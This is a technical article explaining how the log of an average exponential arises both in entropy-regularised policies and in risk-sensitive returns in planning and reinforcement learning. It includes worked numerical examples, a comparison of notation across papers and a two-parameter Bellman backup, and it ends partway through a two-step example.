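# Planning and reinforcement learning objectives with separate parameters for policy entropy and for return risk

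## Random actions, random outcomes and the formula they share

Planning and reinforcement learning are two ways of working out how an agent (a robot, a trading program, a player in a game) should act when its choices have consequences over many steps. A planner computes a course of action from a model of the world, while a reinforcement learner improves its behaviour by trial and error. The agent may draw its actions at random, perhaps to explore or because finding the best action takes too much effort. The same action in the same situation may also lead to different results.

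An agent can control how randomly it acts, but not the randomness in its environment. Yet researchers who add a policy entropy term to an objective and researchers who model attitudes to risk often arrive at the same expression, the logarithm of an average of exponentials. Some objectives contain this expression twice, each time with a separate parameter. Why does the same formula appear in both cases, and does it mean the same thing in each?

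### States, actions and the Bellman backup

The usual setting is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state s, which holds everything about the situation that matters for what comes next, and it picks an action a. It receives a reward r(s,a), and the next state is s′ with probability P(s′|s,a). A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards along the way, with later ones shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

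R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

An ordinary agent maximises the expected return. Write V(s) for the best expected return from state s onwards, and Q(s,a), the Q-value, for the expected return from taking action a now and acting as well as possible afterwards. Then

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)

V(s) = maxₐ Q(s,a)

A Bellman backup computes the values on the left from those on the right by taking an average over next states and a maximum over actions.

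Maximizing expected utility gives no weight to policy entropy or return risk. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) point out in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* that an agent with this objective always has a deterministic optimal policy, and that it ranks two actions as equal whenever their expected utilities are equal, however different their variances. To value random actions, one has to replace the maximum over actions with a soft maximum, and to account for risk, one has to replace the average over outcomes with a risk-sensitive one. The log of an average exponential can serve as both replacements, because it moves continuously from a minimum through an average to a maximum as its parameter changes.

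### Entropy and relative entropy

The entropy of a distribution p is

H(p) = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

The entropy H(p) is zero when one option has probability one, and its maximum is log n, when n options are equally likely. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, give a counting argument for entropy. They consider dropping N items at random into n equally likely buckets, and count the arrangements that fill the buckets in the proportions p. For large N, the logarithm of that count divided by N approaches H(p), so a distribution with higher entropy can arise in more ways.

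If the buckets are not equally likely, relative entropy (also called the KL divergence) takes the place of entropy:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)]

Relative entropy, KL(p‖q), measures how far p departs from a reference q. It is infinite if p gives positive probability to an outcome that has zero probability under q. When q is uniform over n options, KL(p‖q) = log n − H(p), so penalizing departures from a uniform reference is the same as rewarding entropy, up to a constant. Relative entropy is never negative. Since log y ≤ y − 1, the average under p of log(q/p) is at most the average of q/p − 1, which is at most zero. It is zero only when p and q are the same. The proof below uses only these last two properties.

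### The identity

Let q be a distribution, X a bounded quantity and k any number except zero. For positive k,

(1/k) log E_q[exp(kX)] = max over p of { E_p[X] − (1/k) KL(p‖q) }

For negative k the same equation holds with a minimum in place of the maximum.

To prove it, define a tilted distribution t(x) = q(x) exp(kX(x)) / Z, where Z = E_q[exp(kX)] makes the probabilities sum to one. Then log(p/t) = log(p/q) − kX + log Z. Average both sides under p, divide by k and rearrange:

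E_p[X] − (1/k) KL(p‖q) = (1/k) log Z − (1/k) KL(p‖t)

Only the last term on the right depends on p. It is zero at p = t, and KL(p‖t) is positive for every other p. The total therefore reaches its maximum at p = t when k is positive and its minimum there when k is negative. In both cases its value at t is (1/k) log Z, the left-hand side of the identity.

The result is old. Jia (2024), in *Continuous-time Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning via Quadratic Variation Penalty*, credits it to Donsker and Varadhan, while *Risk-Sensitive Investment Management via Free Energy-Entropy Duality* (2026) takes it from a 1996 paper by Dai Pra and colleagues, under the name of a duality between free energy and relative entropy. *Kullback-Leibler-Quadratic Optimal Control* (2020) states the version for k = 1, with the tilted distribution as the unique optimum. Papers that work with costs need some care.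 In *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) the quantity is a cost C, the price of relative entropy is λ, and the identity reads

−λ log E_q[exp(−C/λ)] = min over p of { E_p[C] + λ KL(p‖q) }

This is the positive-k case with X = −C, so the "min" here carries no pessimism at all.

For example, suppose a fair coin pays 2 on heads and nothing on tails. With k = 1, the left-hand side is log[(1 + e²)/2], or about 1.43. The tilted distribution puts 88% on heads, which raises the average payoff to 1.76, and its relative entropy to the fair coin is 0.33. Subtracting the relative entropy from the average payoff gives 1.43, the same as the left-hand side. With k = −1, the tilted distribution puts 12% on heads, which lowers the average payoff to 0.24. The relative entropy is still 0.33, but it is now added, for a total of 0.57.

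The expression approaches the largest value of X as k goes to plus infinity, the average as k goes to zero, and the smallest value as k goes to minus infinity. *Free Energy and the Generalized Optimality Equations for Sequential Decision Making* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) gives each node of a decision tree its own k and uses these limits to represent the agent's choices, chance events and an opponent's moves with one formula.

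### When the agent picks the distribution

Let the options be actions. Take q to be a reference policy ρ(a|s), which one can think of as the agent's habit, let X be the Q-value, and set k = 1/τ with τ positive. The identity becomes

τ log Σₐ ρ(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/τ) = max over π of { Σₐ π(a|s) Q(s,a) − τ KL(π‖ρ) }

The agent chooses π and incurs a penalty for departing from ρ. The action temperature τ is the penalty rate, in units of reward per nat. The left-hand side is the soft value, and the policy that attains it is the Gibbs policy, with probabilities proportional to ρ(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/τ).

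If the two sides of the coin are instead two actions worth 2 and 0, and the agent's habit is to take each half the time, then with τ = 1 the agent takes the better action 88% of the time. Its expected reward minus the penalty for departing from the habit is 1.43. Always taking the better action would give only 1.31, because that policy is log 2, or about 0.69 nats, from the habit.

The two papers have different reasons for putting a weight on relative entropy. *Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Grau-Moya, Leibfried and colleagues, 2016) starts from an agent with limited capacity to deliberate. Deliberation turns a prior strategy ρ into a final strategy π, and the relative entropy between them can be at most K. The weight is the Lagrange multiplier of that limit, which is the rate at which a slightly larger K would raise the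 expected reward. *Risk-Sensitive Soft Actor-Critic for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning under Distribution Shifts* (Enders, Harrison and Schiffer, 2024) builds on soft actor-critic, an algorithm that trains one network to choose actions and another to estimate Q-values. Soft actor-critic adds an entropy bonus to the reward so that the agent keeps exploring. This bonus is equivalent to a penalty on relative entropy to a uniform reference, so the mathematics is the same even though the motivation isn't limited deliberation.

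### When the distribution belongs to nature

Now let the options be outcomes, with q their actual distribution, X the return, and k = β, the risk parameter. The agent no longer chooses p, and the left-hand side has an older meaning from the economics of gambles.

An agent with exponential utility values an amount x at u(x) = exp(βx)/β. The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure reward c that the agent values as much as the gamble, so that u(c) = E[u(X)]. Solving for c gives

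c = (1/β) log E[exp(βX)]

Writers on risk also call this the entropic risk measure. Adding a sure amount to every outcome raises c by exactly that amount, so rewards already in hand do not change how the agent ranks the gambles ahead. For small β the expression has a simple approximation. The logarithm of E[exp(βX)] expands as β times the mean of X, plus β²/2 times its variance, plus terms in β³ and higher. Dividing by β gives

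c ≈ E[X] + (β/2) Var[X]

A negative β therefore penalises variance and a positive β rewards it. For the coin, with mean 1 and variance 1, the approximation gives 0.5 at β = −1 and 1.5 at β = 1, while the true values are 0.57 and 1.43. The approximation is exact when X is Gaussian and poor when β is large relative to the spread of returns. Ortega and Braun's *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* prints the expansion with the wrong sign, a minus before the variance term, which would make the cautious agent it describes risk-seeking.

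The identity gives another interpretation of the same value. A cautious agent values a gamble as if nature had tilted the odds against it and incurred a penalty of 1/|β| per nat of tilt. At β = −1 the agent treats the coin as landing heads 12% of the time, then adds back the penalty of 0.33. At β = 1 it treats the odds as tilted in its favour. Ortega and Braun describe this in terms of other players. With a positive parameter, the agent treats the environment's move as though it were its own. With a negative one, it faces an adversary of limited rationality. At minus infinity the adversary is perfect, and the agent plays the minimax strategy of game theory.

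Jia considers an agent that allows for errors in its model by maximising its expected return under the worst distribution within a relative entropy δ of the model. Using a Lagrange multiplier for that limit leads back to the certainty equivalent with some negative β, whose size depends on δ and on the gamble.

The two cases share a formula because both trade an average against a relative entropy, and optimising that trade-off always yields the log of an average exponential. The agent actually follows the Gibbs policy, but the tilted odds are used only in the valuation, and the coin still lands heads half the time. An agent that maximises needs a positive τ, whereas β can take either sign.

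### Two places where the readings run together

The two readings are easy to confuse. Noorani, Mavridis and Baras (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria*, apply the identity to whole trajectories, the sequences of states and actions that a policy produces. They remark that if the baseline distribution over trajectories is uniform and β is positive, the risk-sensitive objective becomes expected return plus 1/β times entropy, and they conclude that maximum-entropy reinforcement learning is a special case of their approach. They call the assumption of a uniform baseline heuristic, and it is a strong one. A trajectory includes the world's transitions as well as the agent's actions, so maximizing over all trajectory distributions lets the agent choose the transitions too, whereas maximum-entropy methods apply the entropy term only to the actions and keep the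 transitions fixed. A uniform baseline also doesn't depend on the policy that the agent was supposed to improve.

*Exploratory Randomization for Discrete-Time Linear Exponential Quadratic Gaussian (LEQG) Problem* (Lleo and Runggaldier, 2025) studies a linear system with Gaussian noise, where the agent explores by adding Gaussian noise to its controls. Applying the identity to both noises turns the problem into a risk-neutral game with a relative-entropy penalty that has one part for the system noise and one for the exploration noise. Lleo and Runggaldier present this as a justification for entropy regularisation, which other authors add to the objective without deriving it. The algebra is correct, but the penalty in their game restrains an opponent who shifts the means of both noises to raise the agent's cost, whereas soft actor-critic penalises the agent for being predictable. Both objectives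 can be described as "reward minus relative entropy", so telling them apart requires knowing whether the agent or the opponent chooses the distribution.

### Symbols and signs

Notation makes the confusion worse. A large α means an agent that nearly always takes the best action in Grau-Moya and colleagues, but one that acts almost at random in Enders and colleagues. Ito and Kashima minimise costs in *Risk-Sensitive Control as Inference with Rényi Divergence* (2024), so their risk parameter has the opposite sign from the others. The meaning of "temperature" also varies. *Leveraging Stochasticity for Open Loop and Model Predictive Control* (2019) uses it for 1/β, while Ortega and Braun (2012) introduce the multiplier inside the exponential as the "inverse temperature" and soon afterwards write of changing "the temperature" when they mean the same multiplier.

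| Work | Objective | Action temperature τ | Risk parameter β | Risk-averse when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grau-Moya and colleagues | maximise reward | 1/α | β | β < 0 |
| Enders and colleagues | maximise reward | α | β | β < 0 |
| Ito and Kashima | minimise cost | fixed at 1 | −η | η > 0 |
| Jia | maximise reward | λ | ε | ε < 0 |

Grau-Moya and colleagues apply β to the agent's beliefs about which model of the world is correct, while the other three papers apply it to the return.

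The entry for Ito and Kashima depends on the units of reward. The action temperature τ is measured in reward per nat, and the risk parameter β is measured per unit of reward. Recording the same rewards in cents instead of euros requires multiplying τ by 100 and dividing β by 100 to keep the agent's behavior the same, which leaves the product βτ unchanged. Fixing the temperature at 1 means measuring costs in units of τ. For an agent with another temperature, Ito and Kashima's η equals −βτ.

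## What each parameter does in a single decision

Suppose an agent chooses once between two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 1. The gamble gives a reward of 2.4 or 0 with equal probability, so its mean is 1.2 and its variance is 1.44. The reference policy is uniform, and the episode ends after the decision.

The agent first replaces each action's outcomes with a certainty equivalent, which depends on β but not on τ. The safe action is worth 1 at every β, because it has no uncertainty to value. The gamble is worth

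c(β) = (1/β) log[(1 + exp(2.4β))/2]

At β = −1, this is −log[(1 + 0.091)/2], or 0.61. At β = 2, it is ½ log[(1 + 121.5)/2], or 2.06. As β approaches 0, it approaches the mean, 1.2.

The agent then turns the two values into probabilities with the Gibbs policy, which for two actions and a uniform reference is

P(gamble) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(c(β) − 1)/τ))

With β = 0 and τ = 0.5, the inner exponent is −0.2/0.5 = −0.4, which gives a probability of 0.60. The same calculation gives the other entries.

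| | β = −1 | β = 0 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalent of the gamble | 0.61 | 1.20 | 2.06 |
| P(gamble) at τ = 0.05 | 0.0004 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| P(gamble) at τ = 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| P(gamble) at τ = 5 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

Ortega and colleagues describe a sampling procedure that gives the same probabilities and makes the role of τ easier to see. The agent draws an action from the reference policy and accepts it with probability exp((Q − Q*)/τ), where Q* is the highest value of any available action. If it rejects the action, it draws again. At β = 0, the agent always accepts the gamble when it draws it, and accepts the safe action 67% of the time at τ = 0.5 and 96% of the time at τ = 5. At the higher temperature, it therefore almost always takes the first action it draws.

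### Which parameter can reverse a preference

For any two actions a and b, the Gibbs policy gives

π(a)/π(b) = [ρ(a)/ρ(b)] · exp((Q(a) − Q(b))/τ)

Under a uniform reference, the first factor is 1, and for any positive τ the second is above 1 exactly when Q(a) is larger than Q(b). Raising τ brings the ratio closer to 1 but never past it. The probabilities in each column of the table all lie on the same side of one half.

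With an uneven reference, τ can change which action is more likely. Suppose the reference gives the safe action a probability of 70% and the gamble 30%. At β = 0 the agent values the gamble more, but at τ = 0.5 it takes the gamble only 39% of the time, which is above the reference's 30% but still less than half. The gamble becomes the more likely action only when τ falls below about 0.24.

The risk parameter β changes the values themselves. *The geometry of moral decision making* (2025) proves that the certainty equivalent strictly increases with β unless all outcomes are equal. The gamble's value therefore rises from 0 to 2.4 as β goes from minus infinity to plus infinity, and it equals the safe action's value of 1 only at β ≈ −0.28. The mean-variance approximation, 1.2 + 0.72β = 1, also gives β ≈ −0.28. At every τ, the agent prefers the safe action when β is below this value and the gamble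 when β is above it.

Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*, call such a crossing a breakpoint. They study deterministic policies over a finite number of steps, with no entropy term, and show that the optimal policy stays the same between breakpoints as β varies. A deterministic agent can therefore have any attitude to risk. In the example, an agent with τ near zero switches abruptly from always playing safe to always gambling at β ≈ −0.28, while at a higher τ the probability of gambling passes smoothly through one half.

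Random choice is not evidence of risk tolerance. A risk-neutral agent with τ = 5 takes the gamble 51% of the time, and so does a mildly risk-averse agent with τ = 0.5 and β ≈ −0.25. Because different parameter values can produce the same choice frequency, estimating both parameters requires choices from several different problems.

The same confusion arises with people. Experiments had suggested that people with lower cognitive ability are more risk-averse. *Risk aversion relates to cognitive ability* (2016) reports an experiment on a large sample of the Danish population, using choice tasks that varied how random choices bias measured risk aversion. The correlation between risk aversion and cognitive ability was negative or positive depending on the tasks, which suggests that ability is related to random decision making and not to risk preferences. In the table, randomness biases choices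 in both directions, making the risk-neutral agent gamble less often and the agent with β = −1 gamble more often.

When neither action is safe, making the agent more risk-averse can make it choose the riskier gamble more often. If the sure payment is replaced with a milder gamble that pays 1.2 with probability 0.9 and nothing otherwise, then at τ = 0.5 the agent takes the original gamble 56% of the time at β = 0, 32% at β = −1 and 42% at β = −10. Both gambles have the same worst outcome, so an extremely risk-averse agent values both at close to zero. The gap between their values shrinks, and the choice moves back towards the reference. Apesteguia and Ballester (2018) show in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* that this kind of reversal can occur in the random utility models that economists commonly use to estimate risk preferences, and they argue that such estimates may be unreliable. The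 Gibbs policy with a uniform reference has the form of one of these models, the logit.

### The limits

Taking each parameter to its extremes gives several familiar decision rules. The middle row keeps τ at 0.5 for comparison.

| | β → −∞ | β → 0 | β → +∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ → 0 | best worst case (maximin): always safe | highest mean (expected-value maximisation): always gamble | best best case (maximax): always gamble |
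| τ = 0.5 | soft choice between worst cases: gamble 12% | soft choice between means: gamble 60% | soft choice between best cases: gamble 94% |
| τ → ∞ | reference policy: gamble 50% | reference policy: gamble 50% | reference policy: gamble 50% |

In game trees, Ortega and Braun call the first two rules in the top row Minimax and Expectimax. In the work of Grau-Moya and colleagues, where β applies to beliefs about the model, the same two cells are a robust planner and a Bayesian planner. Some papers use the opposite sign convention for β, which would swap the outer columns. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) and *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026) both define the certainty equivalent as −(1/β) log E[exp(−βX)], so a positive β is risk-averse.

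As τ goes to zero, the entropy bonus vanishes, and *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* (2026) recovers the classical problem in this limit. When several actions tie for best, *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the limiting policy as uniform over them, which is right for a plain entropy bonus. Ortega and colleagues state the same uniform limit for a general reference policy, but in that case the tied actions keep their relative weights under ρ. For example, if ρ puts 70% on the safe action and β is exactly at the breakpoint, where the two actions tie, the agent plays safe 70% of the time at every τ.

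As τ grows without limit, the agent stops responding to values. *A Unified Framework for Locality in Scalable MARL* (2026), a paper on systems of many learning agents, bounds how strongly a Gibbs policy can react to a change in its input, and the bound is proportional to 1/τ. In the example, a small change δ in the gamble's value changes the probability of choosing it by at most δ/(4τ).

The agent behaves the same way in all three columns of the bottom row, but the value of the choice depends on β. As τ goes to infinity, the agent comes to act purely from habit, and the soft value approaches the average certainty equivalent under the reference policy, which is 0.5 on the left, 1.1 in the middle and 1.7 on the right.

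Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, use one parameter for both roles. For an actor, plus infinity means perfect rationality, zero means following the prior, and minus infinity means "anti-rational" behaviour, which is always choosing the worst action. For an observer, the same three limits mean extreme optimism, risk neutrality and extreme pessimism. The table has no anti-rational row because τ is positive. An agent that maximises reward has no reason to pick its worst action deliberately, although pessimism about outcomes can be prudent.

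### Changing the units of reward

Multiplying every reward by a positive number c and dividing β by c, as in the conversion from euros to cents, gives

(c/β) log E[exp((β/c) · cX)] = c · (1/β) log E[exp(βX)]

so every certainty equivalent is c times its old value. The Gibbs policy depends only on values divided by τ, so multiplying τ by c as well leaves every action probability unchanged, along with the product βτ.

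Rescaling the rewards without adjusting the parameters can change the agent's behaviour drastically. With τ = 0.5 and β = −1, the agent gambles 31% of the time. If the payoffs are multiplied by ten, the safe action pays 10, but the gamble, which pays 24 or nothing, has a certainty equivalent of only 0.69, so the agent takes it about once in a hundred million decisions. Marthe and colleagues list this sensitivity to scale as a drawback of the entropic risk measure in finance, where amounts come in different currencies, though they add that reinforcement learning usually normalises rewards. Conditional value at risk, the average return over a chosen worst fraction of cases, avoids this problem because it scales in proportion to the rewards.

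For a risk-averse agent, |βτ| is the agent's penalty per nat, τ, divided by the imagined adversary's penalty per nat, 1/|β|. At τ = 0.5 and β = −1, the agent's penalty is half the adversary's.

The product also appears in the policy. Substituting the certainty equivalent into the Gibbs formula gives

π(a) ∝ ρ(a) · (E[exp(βX) | a])^(1/(βτ))

which has the form of the one-step policy in Grau-Moya and colleagues, whose exponent is α/β in their notation. For the safe action at τ = 0.5 and β = −1, the expectation is 0.368 and the exponent is −2, which gives a weight of 7.39. The gamble's weight is 0.545 to the power −2, or 3.36. Dividing 3.36 by the sum of the two weights gives 0.31 again.

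But βτ alone does not determine behaviour, because the size of the rewards relative to τ also matters. Multiplying the payoffs by ten has the same effect on the policy as keeping them and setting τ = 0.05 and β = −10. βτ is −0.5 before and after this change, yet the agent went from gambling often to almost never gambling.

### Does more entropy mean more caution?

In the example, raising τ can make an agent's choices safer or riskier, depending on which action the agent already prefers, even though maximum-entropy methods have a reputation for robustness. Raising τ from 0.05 to 5 cuts the risk-neutral agent's chance of ending up with nothing from 49% to 25%, but raises that chance from almost zero to 24% for the agent with β = −1. The higher τ moves both agents towards the reference policy, which is safer than the risk-neutral agent's original policy and riskier than the other agent's.

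Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, prove that for any temperature and any chosen amount, there is a problem in which adding entropy lowers the conditional value at risk by that amount. Their construction pairs a sure payment with a gamble whose mean is slightly lower but whose worst outcome is terrible. For instance, suppose the safe action pays 1, and the gamble pays 2 with probability 99% and loses 99 otherwise, for a mean of 0.99. A risk-neutral agent without entropy always takes the safe action. At τ = 0.5 it gambles 49.5% of the time, and its average payoff over the worst 1% of cases drops from 1 to about −48.5. With β = −1 the gamble is worth about −94, and the agent avoids it even at τ = 0.5.

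The theorem only shows that such problems exist. If the gamble's mean were 1.01, the agent without entropy would gamble every time, and adding entropy would make it gamble only about half the time. The entropy term depends only on the action probabilities, not on the spread of outcomes.

Policy entropy does give a guarantee against adversarial changes to the rewards. Ashlag and colleagues show that the regularised objective exactly equals the worst-case reward when an adversary sees the policy and then changes each action's reward, within a limit set by τ. In the original example with τ = 0.5 and β = 0, suppose the adversary can lower one action's reward only by raising the other's. Always gambling then guarantees an average reward of 0.85, always playing safe guarantees 0.65, and the 60–40 mixture guarantees 1.11. Randomising helps because the adversary can't concentrate on one action, but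 it doesn't protect against the gamble itself returning nothing.

The best evidence for the claim comes from problems with many steps. In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) train agents to reach a target without entering forbidden states. On a grid with a cliff, the most likely path moves further from the edge as the temperature rises. The agent then takes longer to arrive, but the path is more robust when its actions are noisier than in training. The entropy of a policy that never enters a forbidden state is at most the logarithm of the number of safe actions available. Fewer actions are safe near the edge, so an agent rewarded for entropy gives up some reward to stay where more are safe.

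Splitting an action into variants shows the same effect in a single decision. With τ = 0.5, β = 0 and a uniform reference over all the actions, offering three equivalent ways of playing safe cuts the gamble's total probability from 60% to 33%. Offering three equivalent ways of gambling instead raises it to 82%. The entropy term makes the agent more likely to do whatever it can do in more ways, and in the cliff problem the constraints (or large penalties for breaking them) make that the careful route. Massiani and colleagues assume deterministic dynamics, so the danger in their problems comes from noise in the agent's own actions, not from chance in the outcomes.

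## The Bellman backup with two parameters

One can draw a decision that unfolds over several steps as a tree, in which the agent, an opponent or chance picks a branch at each node. In the 2012 trees of Ortega and Braun, where every node has its own inverse temperature k, a node with reference distribution q over its branches has the value

V = (1/k) log Σ_x q(x) exp(k[R(x) + V(x)])

where x runs over the branches, R(x) is the reward on a branch and V(x) is the value of the node at its end. The computation starts from the leaves and works backwards.

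As before, setting k to plus infinity, zero or minus infinity gives the maximum, the average or the minimum, respectively. Alternating plus infinity at the agent's nodes with zero at the chance nodes gives Expectimax, which is the ordinary Bellman equation. Replacing the zeros with minus infinity gives Minimax, the rule for games such as chess. Backgammon has both dice and an opponent, so its tree needs all three settings, which gives Expectiminimax. Finite values cover the cases in between, such as a moderately negative k for an opponent who usually finds the strongest reply but sometimes misses it.

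### What the inverse temperature measures

Ortega and Braun propose that k is a number of samples. Suppose an agent draws k options at random and keeps the best one. They prove that the distribution of the kept option approaches the Gibbs distribution exponentially fast as k grows. For negative k, the agent keeps the worst of |k| draws.

The theorem is weaker than this interpretation. When k is large, both distributions put nearly all their probability on the best option, so they are close. When k is small, they can differ a lot. With two equally likely options worth 1 and 0, the best of three draws is the better option 87.5% of the time, while the Gibbs probability at k = 3 is 95%. If the better option is worth 10 instead, the Gibbs probability rises to almost 100%, but the best-of-three probability stays at 87.5% because it depends only on how the options rank.

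The rejection sampler of Ortega and colleagues, in which the agent draws actions until it accepts one, is exact at every positive temperature. The average number of draws it needs is

exp((Q* − V)/τ)

where V is the soft value and Q* the value of the best action. Ortega and colleagues simulate a choice among a million policies whose utilities are the squares of evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1. For this problem the formula gives about 19 draws at an inverse temperature of 10 and about 199 at 100.

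Splitting each policy into ten equivalent ones would not change these numbers. Ortega, Braun and Tishby (2014), in *Monte Carlo methods for exact & efficient solution of the generalized optimality equations*, also report that the number of proposals needed for a whole tree is essentially independent of the tree's size. The number does depend on how common good options are. If only one policy in a million were good, an agent with a high inverse temperature would need about a million proposals.

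### Changing the temperature between nodes

The trade-off between reward and relative entropy, applied to a whole path through the tree, has only one inverse temperature. To get from there to a different k at each node, Ortega and Braun change the utilities along with k so that the choice probabilities stay the same. In the later version by Ortega and colleagues, which also preserves the value of the node, moving from k to k′ requires replacing each utility U(x) with

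U′(x) = V + (k/k′)(U(x) − V)

Doubling k therefore halves every option's distance from the node's value if that value and the option probabilities stay the same. With a uniform reference, options worth 2 and 0 at k = 1 give the same node value and probabilities as options worth 1.72 and 0.72 at k′ = 2. Options worth 0.87 and 2.87 at k′ = −1 also do, but there the option with the lower value is more probable.

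We therefore can't infer the inverse temperatures from behaviour alone unless we know the rewards. Ortega and colleagues point out that, as a result, a tree with a cautious agent and a hostile environment is equivalent to one in which the agent picks harmful actions in the hope that the environment will save it. The problem is milder in planning because the task specifies the rewards. The agent can set k at each node and apply the recursion directly, without changing the rewards.

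### Deriving the backup in two steps

A Markov decision process is a tree in which the agent's nodes alternate with chance nodes. Set k = 1/τ at the agent's nodes, with the reference policy ρ, and k = β at the chance nodes, with the true transition probabilities P. Over a finite number of steps and without discounting, the objective is

max over π, ext over p of E[ Σ_t ( r(s_t,a_t) − τ log(π/ρ) − (1/β) log(p/P) ) ]

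Here p is a hypothetical set of transition probabilities, and the expectation is under π and p. The operator "ext" is a minimum when β is negative and a maximum when β is positive.

Suppose the values V(s′) of the next states are already known. For a fixed action, the terms that depend on the current p are the expected next value and the relative entropy between p and P. The identity for the log of an average exponential turns their optimum into a certainty equivalent:

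Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + (1/β) log E[exp(βV(s′))]

The reward r(s,a) stays outside the exponential because the state and action determine it. If the reward also depended on the next state, it would go inside with V(s′).

The agent then chooses its policy, and the same identity with k = 1/τ gives

V(s) = τ log Σₐ ρ(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/τ)

Repeating the two steps from the last decision back to the first solves the whole problem. *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control* (Bhole, Mahmoudi Filabadi et al., 2025) proves this by backward induction. The induction works because raising the value of a later state never lowers the value of an earlier one, so the best plan from a later state onward is also the best one to assume when making earlier decisions.

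Ortega and Braun had already nested the two problems this way in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*. Rosas, Hyland and Polani (2026) write the backup as a single equation in *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making*. Grau-Moya and colleagues use the same nesting for model uncertainty.

Bhole and colleagues minimise costs, but their definition has an extra minus sign that cancels the resulting sign change, so their transition weight equals β and a negative value still means risk aversion. In the two-parameter case, the value equation in their summary table has the transition weight where the policy weight belongs, but the theorem and its proof use the correct weight.

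Rosas and colleagues show the problem with using a different utility function at the chance nodes. A Bellman recursion requires that adding a sure reward raise the value by exactly that amount, and among certainty equivalents only the exponential family, with the plain average as its limit, has this property. An agent with square-root utility values an even chance of 4 or nothing at 1 when it has nothing, but the same gamble adds 1.85 to the value of its position when it already has 5. Its planner would therefore have to record the rewards collected so far as part of the state.

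With exponential utility and no entropy term, the undiscounted recursion gives the certainty equivalent of the total return. *Beyond Expectation* (2026) explains that this no longer holds with discounting, because the recursion then evaluates a nested criterion instead of a static one.

### The exponent 1/(βτ)

Substituting the first step into the second gives

V(s) = τ log Σₐ ρ(a|s) exp(r(s,a)/τ) · (E[exp(βV(s′))])^(1/(βτ))

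The exponent converts from one scale to the other. The expectation weighs next states on the scale of β, while the agent compares actions on the scale of τ. If z(s) = exp(V(s)/τ), the last factor becomes

(E[z(s′)^(βτ)])^(1/(βτ))

This is a power mean of order βτ. Order 1 is the arithmetic mean, the limit at order 0 is the geometric mean, and order −1 is the harmonic mean. The backup is linear in z only at order 1. A lower order gives more weight to poor next states. With τ = 1 and two equally likely next states worth 2 and 0, the values of z are 7.39 and 1. Their arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means are 4.19, 2.72 and 1.76. The logarithms of these means, 1.43, 1.00 and 0.57, are the certainty equivalents at β = 1, 0 and −1.

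The exponent also determines how strongly the policy responds to differences in risk. Suppose two actions have equal rewards and equal reference probabilities, but E[exp(βV(s′))] is 10% larger for the first. If β is negative, the first action has worse prospects. At β = −1 and τ = 0.1, the exponent is −10, and the agent takes the first action 0.39 times as often as the second. At τ = 4, the exponent is −0.25 and the ratio is 0.98.

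In the tree sampler of Ortega and colleagues, the exponent is a number of successes. The agent proposes an action and then tests it by sampling what might follow. When the inverse temperature changes from 1/τ at the agent's node to β at the chance node, the sampler demands 1/(βτ) successful tests in a row before it accepts the action. At β = 1 and τ = 0.5, that is two. For a fractional number, the sampler tolerates some failures. (The derivation in the paper prints the ratio upside down, but the pseudocode has it the right way round.)

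The sampler doesn't work for negative β. The correct acceptance probability contains the reciprocal of an average, but the sampler takes the reciprocal of each draw, which gives the average of the reciprocals instead. For next states worth 2 and 0 with β = −1, τ = 1 and a target value of 2, the acceptance probability should be 24%. The sampler accepts 57% of the time, which is the correct rate for β = +1, so a risk-averse agent that planned with it would act like a risk-seeking one.

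### An opponent of limited strength

When β is negative, the opponent implied by the certainty equivalent moves at every step. After seeing the agent's action, it replaces the true transition probabilities with

p(s′) ∝ P(s′|s,a) exp(βV(s′))

Because the penalty for this shift is 1/|β| per nat, the opponent can barely change the transition probabilities when β is near zero. It also can't use a transition to which P assigns zero probability. Bhole and colleagues conclude that in deterministic environments the opponent has no alternative to the one possible next state, so β has no effect at any τ.

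The penalty per nat is fixed, but the opponent shifts the transition probabilities further when the next states differ more in value, because the same shift then lowers the expected value more. Jia's limit δ on the relative entropy instead fixes the maximum shift and lets the penalty per nat vary.

As β goes to minus infinity, the penalty for the shift vanishes and the opponent picks the worst next state that has nonzero probability. Rosas and colleagues equate this limit, combined with τ → 0, with the robust Bellman equation, where an adversary picks the transition distribution from a set. The two match when the set contains every distribution over the possible next states. Most robust planners use smaller sets, which Rosas and colleagues need a more general notion of uncertainty to cover.

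### How the agent's own unreliability creates risk

Ortega and Braun's *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* discusses four combinations of the two parameters, none of which pairs a positive τ with a negative β. The parameters interact in that case, and a two-step problem is enough to show how.

Suppose an action leads with equal odds to a harmless state worth 0 or to a second state, where the agent must choose between rewards of 0 and −4. The reference policy is uniform. A perfect agent would always choose 0 in the second state, so the action would carry no risk at all. An agent with a positive τ has the soft value

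τ log[(1 + exp(−4/τ))/2]

in the second state. The chance node then combines this value with 0.

| | τ = 0.1 | τ = 1 | τ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of choosing −4 in the second state | almost 0 | 2% | 27% |
| Soft value of the second state | −0.069 | −0.675 | −1.520 |
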